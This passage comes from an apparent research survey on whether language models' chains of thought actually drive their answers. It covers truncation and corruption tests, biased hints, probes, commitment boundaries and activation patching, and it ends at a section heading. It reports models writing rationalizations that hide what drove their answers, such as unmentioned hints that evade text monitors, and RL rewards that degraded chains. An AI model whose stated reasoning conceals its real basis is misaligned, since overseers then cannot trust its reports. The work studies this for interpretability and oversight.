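In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that an inserted error is more likely to affect the answer when the question is hard. They corrupted one step in chains that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, deleted the later steps and had the model continue from the corrupted step. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The model's usual accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively.

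The GSM8K chains had altered numbers, while the chains in the other sets had misleading sentences, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations. Task difficulty mattered far more than the type of edit. Misleading sentences changed the answer in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers changed it in 64.5% of cases on a difficult arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

But the inserted error does not cause every wrong answer. On hard questions, a model may go wrong even when it continues from a correct step. Two people read a sample of 500 continuations and disagreed with some of the automatic labels for BIG-Bench Hard. In one group of answers that a simple rule had attributed to the inserted error, they judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of cases.

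The opposite result is also hard to interpret. Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model "ignores its own reasoning", because it usually reached the right answer on GSM8K without mentioning the error. But the model may have recalculated the step from the question and written the correct number, in which case its answer still depended on the new part of the chain. It is also uncertain how often a model silently ignores an error and how often it corrects one. Between 4% and 89% of the continuations that did not follow the error counted as ignoring it, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the language model that labelled them.

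Some of the questions may have been easy enough to solve without the chain. If a model can do a three-step problem in one pass, it can give the right answer after almost any edit to the chain. That result would not show how the same model handles a problem with 300 steps. The mathematics problems in von Recum and colleagues' study have the same limitation, because all nine models could already solve them.

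### Using the scores as training rewards

If edits measured how much reasoning a chain contributes, training a model to score higher on these tests should make its chains more useful. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B with reinforcement learning on logic problems and number puzzles. One version was rewarded for correct answers and the right format. Other versions earned an additional reward if their correct answers were sensitive to a particular edit.

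Rewarding sensitivity to truncation made the chains worse. In two versions trained with different truncation scores, the average chain shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350 and 316, and only 27% and 30% of the chains explicitly derived the final answer. On five kinds of problem that were not in the training data, both versions solved 34.2%, compared with 41.8% for the version trained without the extra reward and 37.0% for the original model.

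Yu and colleagues suggest that a model's truncation score can rise when its chain contains less useful information. The final answer is then closer to a guess, and deleting any of the text can easily change it. A high score can therefore reflect an unstable answer rather than one that follows from the steps.

Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes had a different side effect, reducing the share of chains with self-correction from 18% to 12%. On an arithmetic puzzle, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A model that never checks its work is more likely to carry an inserted mistake through to its answer, so the reward discouraged the checking that helped the models tested by von Recum and colleagues recover.

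Yu and colleagues propose a score based on shuffling a chain's lines. They use a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the log-probability of the original answer after the original chain and after two shuffled versions. The score is the first log-probability minus the average of the other two, so it is higher when shuffling makes the answer less likely.

They also inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different positions in a chain, without changing the reasoning. Depending on the position, the truncation score varied between 0.25 and 0.68 and the score for added mistakes between 0.36 and 0.54. The reordering score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. This supports Garcia's point that the older tests are sensitive to where the answer appears.

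Training with the reordering score kept the chains long, at 1,762 tokens on average, and 74% of them derived the answer. Accuracy on the new kinds of problem was 46.8%, compared with 43.8% for the next-best method. On 500 test problems, that is a difference of 15 correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. The models also became more likely to give the answer a hint suggested, and less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

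Reordering preserves the content of each step, as Yu and colleagues say, but the order can also contain information, as in a plain list of running results. Shuffling such a list may therefore reduce the probability of the answer because the last pass can no longer locate the result it needs, whether or not the model needed the order when it wrote the list.

### The same edits on a chain whose workings are known

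The transformer in the earlier five-cup example certainly uses its chain, so we can use it to check what results these tests would give for such a model. It writes the order of the cups after each of six swaps, working out each order from the one before, and then copies the last order as its answer.

| Edit | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Change the third order and keep the later ones | Correct |
| Change the third order, delete the later ones and let the transformer continue | Wrong, with A and B exchanged |
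| Delete the last three orders and force an answer | Wrong |
| Delete the last three orders and let the transformer continue | Correct |
| Shuffle the six orders and force an answer | Correct one time in six |

Changing the third order has no effect if the later orders remain. An experimenter who made only that edit would conclude that the transformer ignores its third step, even though it needed that step to write the fourth. If the chain also ended with a sentence naming the final order, and the transformer relied on that sentence, shuffling would not affect the answer either. These edits change what the transformer reads at the end, after the serial computation is finished.

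Only the second edit tests whether the transformer builds each step on the one before. In a reasoning model, even this test can be inconclusive, because the model may go back to the question and write out the swaps again. The experimenter would then have to read the continuation to see whether the model continued from the altered order or started over.

Six swaps are also too few to test a deep model, which could follow them in a single pass and ignore the chain. Von Recum and colleagues' logic questions include puzzles in which seven objects change places, but these are short as well. A better test would use more swaps than the model can follow without writing out steps. For the four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained, that limit was about 30 moves. None of these studies changed one step in the chain for a shuffle that long and then let the model continue.

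## Answers settled before the chain ends

Editing a finished chain shows what a model reads when it answers, while related experiments test when the answer became fixed. If a model already has its answer when it starts writing, the chain may be a post-hoc rationalization. Lanham and colleagues point out that the chain always comes before the answer, so this order is not evidence that the chain caused the answer. A post-hoc chain can still be accurate. For example, a model might work out 7 × 8 in one pass and then write a multiplication that matches what it did.

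*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains that the model uses to reach its answer (computation) from chains that play no causal part in producing it (rationalization). The chains in the expressivity proofs are all computation. A trained model could write either kind, depending on the question.

### Hints and biased prompts

The best-known examples of rationalization come from prompts that push a model towards a particular answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which according to *BeHonest* (2024) require advanced deductive reasoning, and gave them worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their chains gave plausible arguments that didn't mention it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes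 other ways to bias a prompt, such as suggesting an answer, mislabeling a worked example, or putting a black square next to the correct option in every example and next to a wrong option in the real question. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, too, often fail to mention a hint that affected their answer.

A hint makes the task much easier because the model can answer by copying a letter from the prompt. Attention can do this in a single layer, so the model doesn't need the chain for serial computation. These experiments show that models can write steps that look like the source of an answer when the answer came from something else, but they don't show what the chain does when the model has no other way to get the answer.

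A chain that leaves out the hint can still affect the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted option. For every model, question set and type of hint, at least 80% of the chains in these cases did not mention the hint. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced these chains with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% in one of them. They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain, and found that part of its influence passed through chains that never mentioned it. The hint may lead a model to write an argument for option C, and the argument may then lead it to choose C. The model would then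 be using the chain's tokens to reach its answer, even though the chain is a poor record of why it chose C.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization in models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare the same two things in opposite order, so that one answer must be yes and the other no. One pair asks whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

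Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. One chain included the argument that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of a place in the southern hemisphere. The same argument shows that the answer to the second question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those chains included the claim that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

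Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong went against that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

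Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards one answer and then construct a chain to support it. Using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden vectors, they could partly detect the lean before the chain began. They have not ruled out another explanation they mention, that the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer.

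In some pairs, the model gave different release dates for the same film. The answer depended on the chain if the model recalled a wrong date, wrote it down and answered from it, but not if it had already chosen the answer and picked a date to fit. Either way, most of these questions need only two remembered facts and a comparison, which a single pass can handle, so they provide little evidence about chains on tasks with many steps.

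### Reading the answer before the chain begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden vector at the last token before the chain. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. To build each probe, they averaged the vectors for questions the model went on to answer yes and subtracted the average for those it answered no. The probe scores a new question by how closely its vector points in the direction of that difference.

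The table compares the probes' scores with the effect of a chain on accuracy, averaged over the five models. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Average gain from a chain, in points | Average probe score | Range of probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
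| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 9.4 | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 |

The final answer was easiest to predict in advance on the tasks where the chain helped least. Cox and colleagues conclude that on the logic questions, the models work out the answer while writing the chain. But the pattern is loose. Chains helped almost as much on the sports questions as on the logic questions, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. Among the logic results, Gemma 2 9B had the highest probe score and also gained the most from its chain, 24 points. Its probe may have picked up features of the question that make one answer more likely, rather than an answer the model had already worked out.

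An answer that a probe can read in advance may still change if the chain contradicts it. The models did not need a chain to answer the anachronism questions. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with one that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the hidden vectors while the model was writing, a technique called steering. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. When they steered Gemma or Qwen towards a wrong answer, the chain sometimes contained invented facts to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Because they steered at every token of the chain, the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not whether it does so directly or through the false statements in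 the chain.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes decode the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain often justified the new decision. Choosing whether to use a tool probably takes little serial computation, so an early decision is unsurprising.

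Settling on an answer before the chain differs from producing an unfaithful chain. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without a chain mostly on questions where they already had a strong belief. Unfaithful chains were more common where the belief was weak.

### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

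- An attention probe combined the hidden vectors of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to some than to others, and estimated a probability for each of the four options. A probe that read only one token's vector did little better than chance.
- Forced answering gave the model's own choice at that point.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. It named an option if the text so far indicated one and otherwise replied "N/A".

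On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

They measured this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference between the slopes at every 5% of the chain, and averaged the differences.

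| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences between how fast the monitor and the probe improved, not shares of performative chains. If the slopes are gains in accuracy per whole chain, 0.417 means that the monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe between the beginning and the end. A probe that is right from the start has little room to improve, whereas the monitor starts low because the early text doesn't yet favour an option. A value near zero means that the two improved at the same rate, which can happen even if the probe stays slightly ahead throughout. For GPT-OSS, the value on GPQA-Diamond was still about half the value on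 MMLU, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker than for DeepSeek-R1.

Most MMLU questions test recall, and Sprague and colleagues found that chains add little on such questions. A large model can often retrieve the answer in one pass, which leaves no serial work for the chain. Results for smaller models fit this explanation. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The smaller model presumably stores fewer of the answers and has to work out more of them in the chain.

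Boppana and colleagues also tested whether backtracking and sudden realizations reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. About 2.0% of the steps in these chains were reconsiderations, realizations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief, but the rate in the high-confidence chains was still nearly half the rate in the others. Depending on the model and the questions, a written change of mind tended to come before or after a shift in the probe's output, or showed neither tendency.

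If the answer is fixed early, a program can save tokens by stopping the chain once the probe's confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% and used 50% fewer tokens. The paper's headline figures are different, with savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

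### What a readable answer means

A probe may detect the option a model is about to name rather than a settled answer, because the model's hidden vector just before it writes the name must contain the information needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, therefore trained two probes at each position, one for the option the model would mention next and one for its final answer.

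Qwen3.5-4B used a chain of thought to solve almost all of a set of artificial puzzles in which a model has to follow rules to choose between several candidates. At the token before its first mention of a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A second probe identified the final answer 22% of the time, where guessing would give 19%. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

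This is roughly what we would expect if the model worked out the answer in its chain. However, the probes were small and read only one position, and Han and colleagues stress that failing to detect an answer does not prove it is absent.

Han and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option the chain would mention. Before the chain had referred to any option, the probe for the final answer was 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions itself. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, and the researchers could not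 determine which of these reversed the result.

The early predictions on MMLU are therefore probably not just a sign of the next word. But a good prediction does not show that the model has stopped considering alternatives. Boppana and colleagues print a chain about the output of a line of Python code. The probe initially favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer. An experimenter who treated 90% confidence as a decision would have recorded the wrong answer as final and dismissed the correction as performative.

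### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point at which forced answering begins to give the final answer. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the chain into sentences and cut it after each one in turn, including a version with no chain at all.
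2. After each cut, close the model's reasoning and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the answer and the model's confidence *pᵢ*, the probability of its most likely next token after sentence *i*.
4. Calculate the increase in confidence from each sentence, *pᵢ* − *pᵢ*₋₁. The sentence with the largest increase is the commitment boundary.

If confidence is 0.20 after sentence 10, 0.25 after sentence 11, 0.93 after sentence 12 and 0.95 after sentence 13, the boundary is sentence 12, where it rises most. In gpt-oss-20b's chains, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumped rather than growing steadily. Finding the largest increase does not guarantee that the model has reached its final answer, since it could be confident of a wrong one. But Scalena and colleagues report that confidence stayed high after the boundary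 in all the chains they analysed.

The jump is consistent with the prediction that forced answers improve quickly once the remaining steps fit into one pass. It would also occur if the model wrote its answer in that sentence and the forced answer repeated it.

Scalena and colleagues left out chains for questions that the model could answer correctly without one. They also required the full chain to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, and removed cases in which a provisional answer and the final answer began with the same token. They therefore excluded the kind of question that produced most of the early answers on MMLU.

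Even so, the boundary came well before the end. On average, it fell 13% to 23% of the way through the chain for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results, but the difference may arise because the exclusions removed many of the easiest questions.

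Before the boundary, the models often had high confidence in an answer that they later abandoned. On a set of mathematics problems, chains with at least one such provisional answer averaged 688 tokens, while chains that went straight to the final answer averaged 306. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem repeatedly, many of the provisional answers recurred. The early part of the chain therefore did more than present an answer chosen in advance.

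### Corrupting numbers on either side of the boundary

To test whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME 2025. They changed each selected number by between 1 and 5 and then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and altered numbers only after the boundary. In the other, they removed everything after the boundary and altered numbers in the remaining text.

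| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered after the boundary | Same answer, altered before the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

Scalena and colleagues take this as evidence that the steps after the boundary are epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. When the later text is corrupted, the model can still read an intact early part that is enough by itself to give the answer, whereas when the early part is corrupted, the model has nothing else to read.

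The early part may also already state the answer, which is the problem Garcia identified in tests of finished chains, but copying one number would not fully explain the results. If the answer depended on a single number, it should stay the same 80% of the time when 20% of the numbers are altered, and 50% of the time when half are altered. The observed rates of 61% and 27% are close to the 64% and 25% expected if two numbers had to remain intact. This calculation is rough, since some numbers matter more than others and a long number may consist of several tokens, but it suggests that the final pass used little of the text, though more than one stated result.

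Altering half of the numbers in the later text also changed 28% of the answers, even though the model could still read an intact early part. The model evidently reads the later steps, which in an unaltered chain agree with what it has already computed.

### Differences between tasks

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to translate the model's hidden vectors into next-token probabilities. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having arrived if that answer had appeared anywhere in the chain so far. Their alignment score is the share of steps at which both or neither were true.

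The average score was 0.619. Scores ranged from 0.914 for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, a set of explicitly structured logic questions, to 0.044 for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which requires planning a route through a graph. Every model scored below 0.37 on ProsQA. Li and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the model. On MMLU-Pro, however, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. It is hard to see why the middle-sized model would reason so differently, so some of the variation may come from the measurement. The measure would also count a chain as having arrived at the answer if it mentioned the correct option only to consider it.

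In 58% of the detected disagreements between the two measures, the committed answer had already stabilized and the model kept writing. The answer never changed during these steps in a sample of 314 chains, but this is less informative than it sounds, because steps were only put in this category if they had almost no effect on the answer's probability.

Li and colleagues ran a better test by replacing the text of these steps with text from elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at one of these steps also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step. The finished answers therefore depended little on these steps.

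Li and colleagues also report that alignment tended to be lower where a chain raised accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation came mainly from ProsQA, and it was not statistically significant when they used ranks instead of the scores themselves. Low alignment does not necessarily mean an early answer, since the score also drops when the text contains the correct option before the model favours it. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding of Cox and colleagues that answers are harder to predict in advance where chains help.

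### Checks that find nothing wrong

Much of what reasoning models write after reaching an answer is checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each point where a chain reached a candidate answer, and treated everything after the first candidate as reflection.

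More than 90% of the reflections kept the previous answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct.

In many chains, the commitment boundary may simply be the point where the model first writes its answer. If reflection takes up 17% to 48% of the tokens, the first candidate answer appears between 52% and 83% of the way through the average chain. That range overlaps with the 43% to 68% for the boundary in gpt-oss-20b, though the studies used different problems and mostly different models. Gemma 4's boundaries are too early to fit this comparison. Even if the answer is fixed when the model first writes it, it could still be the product of everything written before it.

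Later steps may also be useful as checks, even when they leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. Its first answer is right in 80 of them, and checking corrects 3 of the 20 mistakes. An experimenter who examined only the other 97 chains would find that the checks had no effect, although checking eliminated 15% of the errors overall. The checks on the 80 correct answers could have been useful if those answers had been wrong, and the model had no way to identify the wrong answers before checking.

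An experimenter therefore has to introduce an error to test whether the answer depends on a check. Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps into chains and let the models continue, and the models usually detected the errors and recovered. Scalena and colleagues altered the numbers before the boundary but forced an answer immediately, so the model could not write its usual checks. If it had continued, the later steps might have restored the right answer in some of the 39% of cases where it was lost.

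A model may write "Let me verify this" and then just repeat the previous line, or it may confirm a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues count a reflection that repeats the same wrong answer as confirmatory, but such a check has failed to catch the error. The small gain in accuracy shows that most of the text after the first answer adds little for its length.

Kang and colleagues found another use for the later text in training. They trained two ordinary language models on chains cut at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on chains with six candidates gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on chains with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 points from later corrections. Scalena and colleagues caution that forced answering does not measure every function the later text might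 have.

### Serial work before an early boundary

The commitment boundary is measured as a fraction of the whole chain's length, so it depends on how much the model writes after reaching the answer. Suppose a model tracks a ball hidden under one of five cups through 200 swaps, writing ten tokens per swap, and reaches the answer after 2,000 tokens. If it stops there, the boundary is at the end of the chain. If it repeats the whole procedure four more times as a check, the chain has 10,000 tokens and the boundary is at 20%, although the model did the same serial work to reach the answer.

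The theory allows this, because a chain that is always five times longer than necessary still grows in proportion to the necessary length. An answer settled early would conflict with the bounds only if the text before that point stayed short while the number of serial steps the problem requires kept increasing.

Scalena and colleagues selected chains where the model could not give the correct answer without a chain, and where the text up to the boundary was enough to produce the final answer. That text therefore either supplied results that the last pass could not compute on its own, or provided extra tokens that gave the model more room to compute in parallel, as dots can. The damage from altering the numbers favours the first explanation, since dots contain no numbers to alter.

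## Measurements inside the model: are written steps read back as state?

In the constructions, each forward pass reads earlier results from the tokens and computes the next one. The experiments with altered numbers suggest that reasoning models use results they have written, but they don't show how a pass gets from one result to the next. To find out, some researchers have changed a single intermediate value and checked whether the following steps change to match. Others have looked for such values in the network's hidden vectors and tried to change them there.

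### Editing a carry in a written addition

Suppose a model adds 367 and 285 column by column. It writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1", then "6 + 8 + 1 = 15, write 5, carry 1", then "3 + 2 + 1 = 6", and finally "The answer is 652." An experimenter changes the first carry from 1 to 0. The table shows what three kinds of model would answer.

| What the experimenter does after editing the carry | Model that reads the chain as state | Model that recomputes from the question | Model that copies a stated answer |
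|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the later steps and the answer line | 652 | 652 | 652 |
| Deletes everything after the carry and lets the model continue | 642 | 652 | Nothing to copy |
| Does the same, but also adds "The answer is 752" at the start of the chain | 642 | 652 | 752 |

The state-reading model adds 6 + 8 + 0, writes 4 and carries 1, so its answer is exactly 10 too low. A model making arbitrary errors would rarely answer 642, so that answer is much better evidence of state-reading than a drop in accuracy. An answer of 652 is harder to interpret, because a model that reads its chain might also reach it by correcting the carry.

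A real model may combine these behaviours. Garcia's small models mostly copied the answer line but made some use of the steps. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports a similar result. On reasoning problems, performance depended mainly on whether the prompt showed the final answer. When the prompt left it out, the models were poor at deriving the answer from the reasoning text.

### Written values as program variables

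Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, applied the second kind of test in the table to multiplication. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write out long multiplication digit by digit, changed one number in a finished chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one chain, they changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4. The model then wrote 59471, the result the procedure gives with the altered carry, instead of 59451.

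Across 9,999 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, the final answer matched the one predicted from the edit in 7,383 cases, or 74%. Some of these tests were easy because the edit changed the result on the last line, which the model only had to copy. On the other hand, 767 of the failures were mistakes in adding the partial products, and the model may have read the altered value correctly before making them.

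About half of the failures were shortcuts. For example, when the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1000, the model changed the next digit accordingly but still gave 7967000 as the result of that line. It had apparently learned to copy a number multiplied by 1 without reading the digits it had just written. The same model can therefore use a written value in one step and ignore it in another.

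Zhu and colleagues also had the model find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Its chain listed the best sum for each cell, which depends on the cells above and to the left. Edits to these sums changed the final answer as predicted more often than edits to the multiplications did.

The words around the numbers seemed to matter little. Models trained on multiplication chains with only numbers and symbols did at least as well as those trained on full chains. The researchers also replaced groups of digits with single vectors that encoded the same values, and multiplication accuracy hardly changed. But when they merged neighbouring cells of the grid, so that one pass had to do up to three comparisons and additions, accuracy fell to nearly zero on values of more than two digits. Apparently, a pass can do only a limited amount of computation between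 stored results. This limit may come from training rather than depth, as it probably did for He and colleagues' shortened chains.

These results show that the answers depended on written values. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the tasks need a chain, because their model failed at larger multiplications without one. But multiplication is in TC0, and GPT-5.5 can do almost all four-digit multiplications in one pass.

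### A lookup table in a small network

It is easier to see how a forward pass uses the latest written result in small networks. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, Cabannes and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on chains of thought develop "iteration heads", attention heads that carry the previous written result to the next step.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked inside small transformers that had learned three of He and colleagues' word problems, including A5. In one test, they put false running products into the chain. The network still wrote the next product almost perfectly after earlier errors, as long as the latest product was correct. When the latest product was false, it wrote the correct next product only 1.7% of the time. He and colleagues' edits to whole chains could not show this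 dependence on the latest product.

The 1.7% score does not show what the network wrote instead. A network that relied fully on the latest token would score about zero, because combining a false product with the next move always gives another false product. Random guessing among the 60 products would score 1.7%.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find how the network computes the next product. This method runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the prediction changes. In the A5 network, the feed-forward layers mattered most. Some attention heads bring the next move to the position of the latest product, and the late feed-forward layers there combine the two. The last layer contributes 72% of the increase in the correct product's score.

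Each new product results from 60 of the 3,600 combinations of a product and a move. The researchers could match each of 90% of the neurons in the last layer to one particular new product. Two combinations activate almost the same neurons if they lead to the same product, and almost entirely different ones if they don't. This pattern closely resembles the lookup table in the five-cup construction.

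The construction works at every length, but networks trained on sequences of up to 20 moves got 99% right at 20 moves, 53% at 23 and none at 30.

Changing the training data also changed how the networks used the latest token. After training on chains with false products, a network wrote the correct next product 90% of the time even when the latest one was false. Using probes, Zhang and colleagues found the true latest product in the network's hidden vectors. They suggest that the network retrieves it from the vectors at the previous position. It might also recompute it from the preceding product. When they trained networks on chains with some products missing at random, the vectors at one position contained the next three products, with the later ones appearing in higher layers. With suitable training data, then, a network can compute several steps in one pass or get the next product right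 despite a wrong token.

### Carries in the hidden vectors of a language model

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for stored values in a general language model, comparing three successive published checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first had learned from example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The second had also trained on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The third had also gone through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

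The task was to add numbers with two, four or six digits. On problems where the model finished its response both with and without a chain, the chain raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The SFT checkpoint's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, but this gain was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two checkpoints' gains.

Dalton trained linear probes to read the carry into each column from the hidden vectors of the SFT and final checkpoints. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over all 32 layers, and the accuracy of always guessing the more common carry value.

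| Where the probe reads | Guessing | SFT checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 57% | 71% | 74% |
| Two-thirds of the way through the chain | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| At the digits of the answer | 57% | 67% | 63% |

The probes were about equally accurate before and after reinforcement learning. However, they did barely better than chance inside the chain, possibly because the model was usually working on a different column at the point where the probes read its vectors.

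A probe can also find a carry that the model never computes. Whether the tens column produces a carry depends mostly on whether its two digits add up to at least 10. If the hidden vector encodes the two digits separately, a linear probe can add them and compare the sum with 10, even if later layers never use that sum.

To test whether the model uses a value, an experimenter has to change it. Dalton tried this in three ways:

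- **Steering.** The first method moved a hidden vector along the probe's direction until it looked like a vector for the opposite carry. This made the answer with the opposite carry no more likely than similar changes in random directions did.
- **A learned swap.** The second method searched for a part of the hidden vector that could be exchanged between two problems with opposite carries. The exchange should change one digit of the answer and leave the rest alone. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one.
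- **Activation patching.** The third method replaced the vectors at the eight tokens before a column's calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry. It never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs.

These failures don't prove that the model has no internal carry. The learned swap also failed on nearly all the pairs used to choose its settings, so the search may not have found the right part of the vector. The carry might be spread over more tokens or layers than the experiment changed, or have a form that these methods cannot isolate. The model may also recompute the carry, since later passes can still read the original digits in the question and add them again after an experimenter replaces the vectors at eight tokens.

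A model that stores its state in the text would be especially hard to patch, because its hidden vectors are only temporary copies of information in the tokens, and changing a few copies leaves the original in place. Zhang and colleagues could find the relevant components in their small network because each pass had one obvious source for the state, the latest token. An explanation in ordinary language may contain several sources, since it can mention a carry twice and also include the digits that produced it.

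### Chains swapped between checkpoints

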